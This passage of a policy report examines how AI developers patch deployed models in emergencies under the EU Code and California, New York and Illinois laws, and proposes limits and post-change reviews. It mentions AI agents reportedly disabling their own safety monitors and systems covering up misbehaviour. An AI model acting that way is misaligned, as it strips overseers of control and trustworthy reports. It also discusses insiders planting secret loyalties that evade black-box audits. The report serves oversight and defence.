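It is debatable whether a retrained classifier triggers all this. The Code counts a model with different safeguards as a different version of that model, and its examples of safeguards include filters on requests and answers. But a company could argue that the jailbreak undermined its explanation and the new classifier restores it, so the patch itself triggers nothing and can go live immediately. This is reasonable if the new classifier blocks everything the old one did and more. But retraining may have made the classifier worse at catching other dangerous requests, and the company would have to decide whether it had before running the tests that could show this.

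Similar rules apply to system prompts. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must describe in the Model Report how they intend their models to operate, and the system prompt is part of that description. Editing the prompt makes the report out of date, but the company needs a new assessment only if the edit materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

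The Code has no emergency exception that lets a company release a covered change before assessing it. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver its report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version without delay. This extension does not alter the duty to assess the change. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The drafters recommended an emergency procedure for updating the Code itself, with immediate effect, in "very rare and exceptional cases".

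### When a patched model counts as similarly safe

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has usually been through the full assessment already. For a new version to qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The new version must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no difference between the two, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

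A classifier patch could meet these conditions within hours because it leaves the main model's abilities unchanged. The company would then not need outside evaluators, which could save weeks, but it would still have to assess a risky change before releasing it.

A company responding to a severe jailbreak may struggle to find a reference model. A model can't serve as a reference if the company has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the jailbreak may rule out the previous version of the same model for that reason. The company would then need another assessed model with similar abilities and working safeguards, and it may not have one. If the jailbreak is trivial, the previous version still qualifies, but there is little hurry to make the change.

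### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they judge whether safeguards are adequate before deployment and how they respond to critical safety incidents (ZwillGen).

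Current rules mainly require developers to disclose changes. A developer can publish the report at the same time as the change, so the law hardly needs an emergency exception. A developer's framework may include a promise to run tests before each change, but the developer writes that promise itself.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a large developer's framework must address when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each developer therefore has some say in which changes count. One might count any retraining of the weights, while another might count only retraining that adds new abilities. A developer could easily conclude that retraining a safeguard classifier does not modify the frontier model, because the classifier is a separate model. It could also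 conclude that editing a prompt does not modify the frontier model.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires a report before or at the release of a substantially modified model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public should find out within that time if it loosened the framework to make an urgent patch comply.

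The federal government has its own framework for evaluating models, which officials reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders can't check whether the framework covers patches to models already in service.

### What the companies' own policies cover

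Company policies concentrate on releasing new models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared who makes release decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether to proceed, then send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", an early sign of a dangerous ability.

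None of these procedures would suit an urgent classifier patch. Anthropic can retrain a classifier in under an hour, so it presumably has a faster way to approve one than a board vote.

Some narrower commitments apply after release. Anthropic has promised rapid mitigations for the most severe cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI has committed to separate tests of settings that could materially affect the risks, and xAI has promised to stop unreviewed prompt edits, without mentioning an exception for urgent ones. None of these commitments specifies who may declare an emergency or how soon the change must be reviewed afterward.

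### Reporting an incident and reviewing the fix

The EU Code and all three state laws require companies to report serious incidents to officials. The company has to say what went wrong, but reporting doesn't involve testing whether the patch caused new problems, so a company could meet every reporting deadline and never finish that review.

Under the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, any safeguard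 that failed and what the company did in response. The AI Office would learn of a patch this way, but might not learn how well the company had tested it.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra. New York allows 72 hours, but under the terms the governor announced, that period begins when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that took two weeks to decide could therefore meet New York's deadline by reporting on day 17, two days after California's deadline. Illinois also requires reports of critical safety incidents, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

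A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has abused it may not lead to an incident report. The Code treats this as a near miss. Companies must consider near misses in their risk assessments, but no reporting deadline applies to a near miss alone.

Two provisions of the Code could still lead to a late review of the patch. A company must update the Model Report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A company that retrained only a classifier might argue that this exception applies. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it followed its own safety framework, and record each departure and the reasons for it. An emergency patch that violated the framework should appear in that record, up to a year after it went live.

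### One patch under four sets of rules

| Question | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Now, to companies that signed | Now | From 1 January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| What triggers a new assessment or report? | Anything that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | A substantially modified model | A substantially modified model | A substantially modified model |
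| Does a prompt or classifier edit count? | Yes, if it undermines that case | Doubtful | Doubtful; depends partly on the developer's framework | Doubtful |
| What must come before a covered change? | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Public report, by the time of release | Public report, by the time of release | Public report, by the time of release |
| Is there an emergency exception? | No; the AI Office can only accept a late report | Little need, since the report can appear at release | Little need, for the same reason | Little need, for the same reason |
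| When must the company report an incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if risk is imminent | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | Report required for critical safety incidents |

Suppose that on Monday evening a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that makes a model help with cyberattacks. Engineers retrain a classifier, confirm that it blocks the jailbreak and adds few refusals of harmless requests, and deploy it at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. Nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm.

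In California, the developer probably only has to do what its own framework promises, both before and after the change. The same would be true in New York and Illinois next year. In the EU, the requirements depend on whether the developer judges that the new classifier undermines its case for the model's safety. If it decides the classifier doesn't, it can release the patch and then update the Model Report within a reasonable time, because the jailbreak itself may have undermined that case. If it decides the classifier does, releasing the patch on Tuesday would break its commitment.

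All four sets of rules thus leave the developer to decide, at least at first, whether a patch is significant enough to count. None of them lists the minimum tests for an urgent patch, names the person who must approve it or sets a date for the retrospective review.

The rules conflict more clearly if the engineers retrain the main model instead. In California, the developer could publish a report and release the new weights on the same day, but the Code would require a full assessment first if the retraining materially changed the model's behaviour. The developer could delay the new weights in Europe alone, but attackers could then look for ways to reach the old version there. A developer that wants one version worldwide would have to meet the stricter rule or restrict access everywhere while it tests.

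Suppose instead that the developer learns on Monday evening that someone has already used the jailbreak to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid. Its first report to the AI Office is due on Wednesday. If the attack counts as a critical safety incident under state law, the developer must also report it to California by Tuesday evening when there is an imminent risk, and to New York by Thursday evening once New York's law applies. The duties to test the classifier don't change.

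### Should the rules allow an emergency exception?

The case for an exception is that strict testing before every covered change would keep people exposed to a known danger. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days. In the earlier invented example, a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, so releasing a patch after one day of testing instead of 28 prevents 270 units. A 20% chance of a regression that does 40 units of harm a day adds an expected 8 units a day, which would cancel that benefit after about 34 days (270 ÷ 8). If the full tests start at once and find the regression on day 28, the faulty patch has been live for 27 days, so patching first is still better than leaving the jailbreak open, though not by much.

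Under the Code, the developer would restrict access while the tests run, but a month without the model could also be harmful. In the same example, patching early has an expected harm of 226 units: 10 from the jailbreak during the first day and 216 from a possible regression over the next 27. Withdrawing the model for 28 days is better only if each lost day does less than about 8 units of harm. A narrower restriction, such as blocking one subject, would make waiting much less harmful.

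The case against an exception is that developers would use it for changes that aren't urgent and then neglect the review. In its first audit, GAO found that US agencies had similarly neglected about a third of the follow-up rules.

This is a good argument against a vague exception, but having no exception creates a similar temptation. A developer that can't declare an emergency can decide that its patch is not "material" or "substantial", and then it doesn't have to explain the urgency or schedule a review. A formal exception would at least make the developer record that it had skipped something. A strict exception, like the one for US nuclear plants, would be better than letting each company decide whether its urgent patches are "material", provided that developers had to notify someone outside the company and finish the tests by a fixed date.

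### Whether outside audits would catch a rushed patch

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor will check whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The bill also barred auditors from having any other financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. New York dropped outside audits from its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports, and California's law doesn't require them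 either.

An Illinois auditor could examine an emergency patch, but the audit's value would depend on the developer's framework. If the developer had committed in its framework to a retrospective review within two weeks, the auditor could ask for the results and report any that were missing. If the framework didn't mention emergency changes, the auditor might have no commitment to check, which gives the developer some reason to leave such commitments out. The audit would also come late, since a patch made in January 2027 would be about a year old when the audit duty begins.

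The White House accord could bring in auditors sooner. In September 2026, six companies signed this voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each is due to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

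None of these deadlines concerns changes to deployed models, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could include emergency changes in its new standards and ask its auditor to check a sample of them, but it could also give the auditor a narrower task. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what makes them independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. This gap is real, although her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

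Desai also mentions a new service from two US organisations, AIUC and the accountancy body AICPA, that combines a conventional audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch a bad patch much sooner than a yearly audit if they covered the part that had changed. But if engineers retrained a classifier every week, they could deploy and replace about a dozen versions between rounds of tests.

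## How emergency routes are misused and what limits them

Current rules leave most of the procedure to AI developers, so developers have to write their own limits on emergency changes. Eight cases from software, regulation and AI show what those limits have to prevent. Most were not strictly emergency changes, but in each, a decision took effect faster than the normal procedure allows, or outside it.

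| Case | What was urgent | Who decided | Review skipped | Time until reversal | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's threat data, July 2024 | Nothing | Staff, using a route approved in advance | Test in a real sensor; staged rollout | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; ten days to restore 99% of machines | Published root cause analysis |
| ChatGPT prompt edit, April 2025 | Flattery that could harm users | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Temporary; a rollback began the next day | OpenAI corrected its first diagnosis but published no tests of the edit |
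| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | Nothing | One employee | Prompt review | Probably 6 to 21 hours | xAI investigated but didn't explain how the edit got past review |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Nothing | Nobody; it was an accident | Not disclosed | About 16 hours | xAI tested the system again but published no results |
| Steel mill deadlines, July 2025 | Mills' difficulty in complying | EPA | Public comment | None; a final rule followed after five months | A court upheld the deadlines without ruling on the urgency |
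| Limits on foreign drivers' licences, September 2025 | A disputed danger on the roads | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Public comment | A court suspended the rule the same year | Judges examined the agency's crash data |
| Cloudflare's killswitch, December 2025 | A flaw in React, but not the killswitch | Engineers following standard procedure | Gradual rollout | 24 minutes | Published post-mortem and a repair programme |
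| Fable 5 shutdown and classifier, June 2026 | A jailbreak of disputed severity | US government, then Anthropic | None known | Shutdown lasted over 18 days; no reported reversal of the classifier | Government testers examined the safeguards; Anthropic published no false positive rate |

In four of the eight cases, the change that did the damage wasn't urgent. How quickly a change was reversed depended largely on how visible the fault was. Cloudflare's alerts caught its errors within minutes, while Grok's posts stayed up for hours. The steel mill rule stayed in force because the agency that could withdraw it wanted to keep it.

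These cases came to light because something went wrong or somebody sued, so they are not evidence of how often emergency routes fail. They are more useful for showing how people get around the checks.

### Forms of misuse

Courts have found that US agencies called ordinary work urgent, for instance after waiting six months or more to act. Other claims are harder to judge. In July 2021 four agencies issued a rule against surprise medical bills without taking comments first. According to GAO, they conceded that the normal procedure might have finished before the underlying law took effect in January 2022, but argued that the organisations covered by the rule would then have had too little time to prepare. The tight timetable was a reasonable argument for speed, but it did not amount to an emergency.

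Such claims are easy to make because the law doesn't define the three grounds for good cause, and agencies tend not to distinguish them precisely. Of the 82 major interim rules for which agencies cited good cause between 2013 and early 2025, 75 cited the public interest, the ground agencies typically use for emergencies. At most 41 of those 75 rules responded to COVID-19, so at least 34 concerned something else. Some of those 34 may also have responded to real emergencies, and GAO didn't assess whether any of the claims were justified.

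Agencies also came to skip the normal procedure more often. GAO found that they issued 18% of major rules without a proposal in 1997 and about 35% from 2003 to 2010. Congress may be partly responsible. For 84 of the 123 rules that GAO examined closely, a law had allowed or required the agency to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content or set a short deadline.

There is much less evidence from corporate IT. Slow approvals give staff a motive to exaggerate urgency, but the State Department audit included only two urgent requests. No published case shows an AI developer passing off routine work as an emergency, so the claim that AI companies misuse emergency routes this way is only an inference.

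Teams may also add unrelated changes to an urgent fix, since a feature that has waited weeks for approval could then go out the same night. Ordinary IT practice may encourage this. *IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, advises organisations to bundle patches into scheduled releases instead of applying them one at a time. Bundling saves work when there is time to test the bundle, but in an emergency it makes a fault harder to trace, and engineers who remove a faulty feature may have to remove the urgent fix with it.

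CrowdStrike clearly shows the harm from exempting a whole category of change. It had decided in advance that pattern files needed no staged rollout, so nobody had to justify sending a file without one. Exemptions can also spread from one check to another. In GAO's second audit, 93% of the major interim rules issued before the pandemic emergency included information on economic effects, compared with only 33% (18 of 55) of those that responded to COVID-19. Thirty of those 55 came from a single loan programme, but the share was still only 72% without them. The executive order that calls for this analysis lets agencies do less in an emergency, so the omissions were not necessarily improper. But an AI developer could also start with a good reason to shorten its safety tests and end up without proper logs.

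A fast category is safer if an objection can stop a change. Agencies sometimes issue a "direct final rule" on a matter they consider uncontroversial. They must withdraw it if they receive adverse comments in time. GAO found 12 major rules of this kind, and the agencies withdrew none. The rules may have been uncontroversial, but the agencies themselves decided whether any comment warranted withdrawal.

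In rulemaking, agencies often leave temporary fixes in place, and more than half of the interim rules in the second audit were never finalised. The evidence for AI is only suggestive, because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic later retested the many apparent hotfixes that Drew Breunig found in Claude's system prompt. A quick fix can reasonably become permanent if it passes a proper review.

Often nobody does that review. Some of the 26 neglected rules in GAO's first audit had an impact of a billion dollars or more a year. No AI developer publishes enough about its emergency changes for anyone to make a similar count.

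### An insider who wants to change a model's goals

People can misuse an emergency route in all these ways because they are in a hurry or find it convenient. An employee who secretly wanted to change a model's goals would be a different problem, because that person would be trying to defeat the review.

*AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that someone could make a model secretly loyal to them. Such a model would appear to serve all its users while favouring one person's interests. The essay proposes protections including audits for secret loyalties, monitoring of what models do, and security to stop insiders tampering with training. These depend on other people being able to examine the model and its training, but an emergency route involves fewer of those people and gives them less time. A colleague who asks awkward questions about the training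 data may also seem to be obstructing an urgent repair.

A later review might not find the tampering. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested black-box audits, which examine a model only through its answers, on models deliberately trained to have narrow secret loyalties. As the title indicates, the loyalties could escape detection. The paper also cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that hidden behaviour can survive safety training and that training against it can hide it instead of removing it. Tampering, unlike an accidental regression, can be designed to pass tests, and an insider might know exactly which ones the company will run. Checks before the change are therefore especially important against insiders.

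An insider who wants to hide a change might still avoid the emergency route and submit a normal change to a board that approves everything. Google's override immediately alerts the security team, and the Financial Conduct Authority suggested that firms may watch emergency changes more closely than others. The argument therefore applies mainly to companies whose emergency route has fewer reviewers and no alert to compensate.

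There is no published case of anyone using an emergency route to alter a model's goals. The closest is the Grok edit of May 2025, which was not an emergency change and was so crude that users noticed within hours. A change that gave a model a loyalty affecting only rare conversations could go unnoticed for much longer.

The best protection is to keep new weights out of the emergency route unless only retraining can stop the harm. A classifier patch can't give the main model a new loyalty, although a tampered classifier could let certain dangerous requests through. AI agents should not be allowed to declare emergencies either. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs in October 2026, and that the company had not determined whether they were following instructions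 too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

### Who may declare an emergency

The good cause exception shows why a company needs a precise written definition of an emergency. The grounds that the Congressional Research Service lists for it are broad enough to cover much more than danger. According to GAO, agencies cited more than one ground for about 63% of the major rules for which they claimed good cause between 2003 and 2010. A company could prevent this by requiring staff to choose one ground and give evidence for it.

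A definition can also be too narrow. The IIA describes emergency changes as corrections to immediate problems that disrupt a service. A jailbroken model usually keeps running normally, so a developer that copied this definition would have no emergency route for fixing some of its models' most dangerous faults.

A better definition of an emergency for AI would borrow two conditions from the nuclear rule: action is needed immediately to prevent serious harm, and no measure the company has already approved is adequate. A team that has known about the fault for longer than the full tests take should normally have to explain why it didn't start them.

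A strict definition will exclude some real emergencies. Attackers might suddenly start using a jailbreak that the company has known about for months and considered harmless, so the definition has to allow for new evidence. The definition could also fail because people disagree about the facts. Anthropic and US officials had the same report about Fable 5 but reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous the technique was, and no wording of the definition would have settled that disagreement.

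Someone other than the author should therefore decide whether the definition applies and approve the change. At xAI, this might have stopped the May edit before it reached users. The IIA also recommends that a person independent of the developers put the change into service. If a company can't separate these roles, the guide calls for extra monitoring. Such monitoring would have helped in Florida, where the state's Auditor General found that only the author of one program's code knew enough to review it.

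The main cost of requiring a second approver is staffing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one approver on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. An on-call rota is cheaper but slower. Approval could also become a formality, as it did at the State Department, where one voter approved requests without reading them. The approver should at least have to write down what evidence they looked at. Requiring a second person makes it harder for an insider to act alone, but it doesn't hinder two insiders who cooperate.

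### What the change may contain

Developers should first try measures they can easily undo, such as suspending accounts, redirecting requests or restoring a tested version. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o supports this approach, because the company could remove the faulty weights without first building and testing new ones. Some measures can be limited to a single session, so other users can keep working. For models that work on long tasks, for example, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user when the model seems to be getting around a restriction.

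Reversible measures can still be disruptive, as the 18 days without Fable showed. They can also be harder to reverse than they look, as CrowdStrike found when it withdrew its file. A developer should therefore practise its rollbacks and count a measure as reversible only if staff have reversed it in a drill.

Before any emergency change goes live, engineers should run a short, fixed set of tests. CrowdStrike would probably have avoided its outage if it had loaded the new file into one real sensor. For a classifier, the tests would include old and new jailbreaks as well as harmless requests. The company should choose the tests in advance, so that a team in a hurry can't drop one it expects the change to fail.

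The set should also grow as the company learns from incidents. OpenAI turned observed failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. But the full set has to stay quick to run. Suppose a company has two incidents a month and adds a five-minute test after each. After two years it would have 48 extra tests, which would take four hours to run one after another. It would need to run them in parallel or remove some.

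A less obvious weakness of fixed tests is that engineers may train the patch on the same examples. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-4o on the kind of ratings it then used to test the model. A separate team could reduce this risk by keeping some test prompts secret from the engineers.

An emergency change should also be limited to what is needed to fix the fault. Cloudflare's outage came from a supporting change, not from the repair itself. Each additional change creates more untested combinations. Three changes that engineers can switch on separately create seven new configurations to check, compared with one for a single change.

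This limit should apply to how many parts of the system the developer changes, not to how many requests the change blocks. A rule requiring a precise block from the start would have prohibited Anthropic's broad initial block on biology questions.

A developer could enforce the limit in software by letting the emergency override replace only the component named in the request. Engineers would then have to file separate requests for other problems they notice during the repair, which would delay some useful fixes. The limit could also delay the emergency repair itself if the team misunderstands the fault and names the wrong component. OpenAI first blamed ChatGPT's system prompt for the flattery, and a limit based on that diagnosis would have delayed the rollback until someone filed a new request.

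### Expiry and a public count

An emergency change should expire automatically unless someone completes the review it skipped. The best evidence for this is the interim rules that agencies have left unfinished, since officials have little reason to return to a rule that stays in force by default. An expiry date makes neglect inconvenient for the people responsible. Expiry shouldn't reopen the flaw that the patch fixed, so access to the affected feature should stop when the patch expires.

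The expiry date should depend on how long the full tests take. In the earlier invented example, setting it 16 days after release would leave three days to act on the results. A limit of 180 days, like the one in the bill on interim rules, would be far too long.

If the review isn't finished before the patch expires, users lose a feature that may be working well. That puts pressure on the company to renew the patch, and repeated renewals would make the expiry date meaningless. The company could limit each patch to one extension, approved by someone more senior than the person who approved the patch.

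Publishing the number of emergency changes would help outsiders notice overuse. Federal auditors at GAO could study interim rules because agencies have to publish each one with its reasons. They found that agencies issued between three and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal before the pandemic, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, then returned to roughly the earlier range from 2023. One would expect this rise and fall in a real emergency. If an AI developer's count rose and never fell, either its safeguards were constantly failing or it was using the emergency route for routine changes.

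The IIA suggests reporting to senior management how many emergency changes were made and how many unauthorised changes bypassed the process. A public version could give quarterly totals and the share of reviews finished on time, without describing weaknesses that attackers could use. However, a company that reports honestly may look worse than one that keeps its figures secret.

A count is also easy to distort by changing labels. In GAO's first sample, agencies used 109 terms for the 554 rules they issued without a proposal. A bill before Congress at the time would have applied only to "interim rules" and missed similar rules with other names. The IRS, the US tax agency, has updated its change management manual to standardise how it measures changes. An AI developer could go further and take the count from its deployment software, which would record every configuration that went live without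 full approval, whatever the engineers called it.

### Do these limits make the response too slow?

One objection to limits is that they slow a company down when it has the least time to spare. There is some evidence for this, since Cloudflare's own security controls slowed its response to an outage. Delay can be disastrous. The IIA cites the breach at the credit agency Equifax, where failure to patch a critical system exposed the personal information of 148 million people.

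But Equifax had failed to apply a patch that already existed, which is very different from spending a few hours checking one. In the invented example, a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day. If approval and the short tests take four hours in total, the delay allows about 1.7 units of harm, compared with the 130 that patching early prevents. The IIA also reports that organisations succeed much more often when they handle patches through a well-defined process, although it gives no figures.

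A four-hour delay would be too long if the jailbreak did 1,000 units of harm a day, because it would allow about 167 units. In that case, the developer should restrict access immediately and test the patch while the restriction is in place. It can approve certain restrictions in advance as standard changes, so that one person on duty can impose them without waiting for an approver or a test. These limits would not have prevented xAI from switching off Grok's account on X hours earlier in July 2025.

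The objection is harder to answer when a restriction would endanger people, as O'Brien and colleagues warn could happen in certain industries. If every tested version also has the fault, an engineer may have to install an untested patch before anyone else can approve it. A developer could allow this with an override like Google's, which works without a second person's consent but alerts the security team at once. The approver would then check the patch within the hour, while it was running.

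## What a review after an emergency model change should require

An expiry date makes someone finish the review but doesn't ensure that the review is good, because a team could meet the deadline by rerunning the same 50 prompts it used on the night of the change. No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for reviewing emergency changes to its models. OpenAI's posts about the flattering GPT-4o and Anthropic's account of Claude Code come closest, but they describe single incidents, and each company decided afterwards what to include.

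The review described here is therefore this report's own, combining lessons from the earlier cases with two established practices, the software post-mortem and the independent accident investigation. The reviewer answers five questions and records the evidence for each answer.

### Was it an emergency?

The reviewer should judge the decision by what the approver knew at the time. If an engineer patched a jailbreak at 2 a.m. because someone had posted it on a public forum, the decision was right even if nobody turns out to have used the jailbreak. The record should include the time of the first report, the evidence of harm, and the approved measures that staff considered and rejected.

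The developer should also search stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique. Reviewers shouldn't judge the approver by the result, which the approver couldn't have known, but it will improve the next estimate of how much harm a day's delay causes.

If there was no emergency, the company should count the case as a misuse of the emergency route and find out why the team avoided the usual procedure. The patch may still be good, so the company should assess it as a normal change.

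### Is the approved version running?

The reviewer checks that the deployed system matches the approved one by comparing the cryptographic hashes in the approval record with those on every group of servers. The comparison should cover the weights, the classifiers, the system prompt, and the threshold and routing settings. The developer should compute the prompt's hash from the final text that reaches the model, because other software can add instructions before then, as it did with Grok in July 2025.

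The reviewer should repeat the comparison at the end, because if someone has edited the prompt in the meantime, the test results apply to a version that is no longer in service.

Even when the hashes match, showing that the right file is on the server, some requests may never reach the classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The reviewer should therefore test the website, the apps and the programming interface with requests that the classifier ought to block, and confirm that it blocks them on each.

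### Did the fix work?

The reviewer should test the patched model against the reported attack, altered versions of it, and a persistent attacker who rewrites each failed prompt. Someone who didn't train the patch should write the altered versions. The number of attempts also matters because, at 95% confidence, 60 failed variants in a row rule out only success rates above about 5%, while 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%.

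The Decoder describes METR's proposals for investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved. They include asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures address that cause. A reviewer who skips these questions could approve a patch that blocks the reported behaviour without fixing its cause.

### What else changed?

A review after an emergency model change should require a full re-evaluation, with results from before and after the change, although the reviewer can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts. The reviewer should also break down false positives by subject.

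If the emergency change had two parts, the reviewer should test each part separately as well as together. That makes four combinations, counting the original system. With more parts, removing one at a time from the full patch may be more practical.

### Should the change stay?

The reviewer should decide separately whether to keep, replace or remove each part of the change. A part that is kept gets a new signed record and joins the approved version. A part that works but is too crude stays in service until a better version has gone through the normal procedure, and the record gives a date for that. Before removing a part, the reviewer has to check that its removal won't bring back the danger and that someone has tested the combination that will remain.

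The reviewer must give the decision and the reasons in writing, so that silence can't count as approval the way it did at the State Department.

### Who should do the review

The author of a patch shouldn't review it, because an author tends to test for the problems they already thought of. The person who approved the patch has a different conflict, because they would have to admit a mistake to conclude that the danger didn't justify skipping tests.

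The people responsible for an emergency change should still explain what they did to the reviewers. In air crash investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), too, the manufacturer often understands the aircraft best. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts to the fact-finding, but its own staff analyse the evidence and its board decides the probable cause. An AI developer could likewise let the person who wrote a classifier explain it while someone from another team chooses the tests and makes the decision.

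For changes that concern catastrophic risks, at least one reviewer should come from outside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that meets this sensible standard may still need the company's permission to see anything. A developer should therefore agree on the outside reviewer's access before an emergency, when it doesn't yet know what the reviewer might find.

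### Deadlines and what happens when one passes

The longer a bad patch stays in service, the more harm it does, so each stage of the review needs its own deadline. The deadlines below are judgements, counted from when the change goes live, and a developer with faster tests should shorten them.

| Emergency change | Urgency and hashes | Variants and false positives | Full review and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
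| Access restriction or rollback | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| System prompt or classifier | 1 day | 7 days | 14 days |
| New weights | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |

Restrictions and rollbacks have the shortest deadlines because there is less to test and users lose something every day a restriction stays in place. New weights are the riskiest change, yet they get the longest period because their tests take longest. The 28 days match the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. To limit the risk, the developer should give the new weights to as few users as the emergency allows until the tests finish.

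Missing the review deadline should automatically trigger a rollback to the last approved version, or restricted access if a rollback isn't practical. Without such a consequence, reviews are easy to abandon, as often happened after US agencies issued interim rules.

If a rollback would bring back the danger that the patch was meant to stop, the patch stays, but the developer restricts the affected feature, for example by sending all requests on that subject to a less capable model. A senior manager outside the team takes over the review and sets one final deadline, allowing at most half the original time. If the review isn't finished by then, the feature goes offline until it is.

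If taking the feature offline would endanger people, the patch has to stay in service even though its review is unfinished. The manager should then report to the chief executive every day and bring in an outside reviewer, and the company should include the overdue case in its published figures. This is a weaker penalty than a shutdown, but it prevents anyone from forgetting the patch.

### Blameless inquiry and deliberate tampering

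Many software companies investigate failures with a blameless post-mortem, a method that engineers at Etsy and Google helped to popularise. The investigators assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew. They write a timeline, look for the conditions that made the mistake likely, and assign each improvement to a named person with a due date. If an engineer skipped a test because the test program kept crashing, for example, they recommend fixing the program.

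The method depends on people telling the truth about their own mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. Accident investigation relies on similar protection from punishment. The NTSB is independent of the aviation regulator and can't fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Companies also need some protection when they admit faults. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic disclosed problems it didn't have to reveal. If the public treated every such disclosure as a scandal, companies would have a reason to search less carefully for problems.

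An employee who deliberately weakened a classifier would benefit from a blameless review, which assumes good faith. They could call the weakness an accident, and the reviewer would look for a better testing procedure. But starting every review with an accusation would make honest engineers say as little as possible.

A company can separate the blameless review from the security check by giving them to different people with different evidence. Security staff would check every emergency change for tampering, so a check wouldn't imply that anyone was under suspicion. They would use records instead of interviews to establish who used the override, where each training example came from, whether anyone altered a log, and whether the change affected anything outside its stated purpose. The blameless reviewers would interview the staff and wouldn't pass their notes to security.

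The company should define in advance what ends this protection. Someone who skipped a step or misread a result would still be protected, but someone who falsified a record wouldn't. If the blameless reviewers found training examples that nobody could account for, they would preserve the evidence, stop the interviews and hand the case over. Under a comparable rule in US aviation, the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime.

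Under this arrangement, an engineer who knows that a case can move to security may still hold something back. The arrangement also depends on trustworthy logs. AI agents now write and deploy code too. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. Neither the engineers nor the agents that make a change should be able to edit its record.

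### METR's assessments of Anthropic

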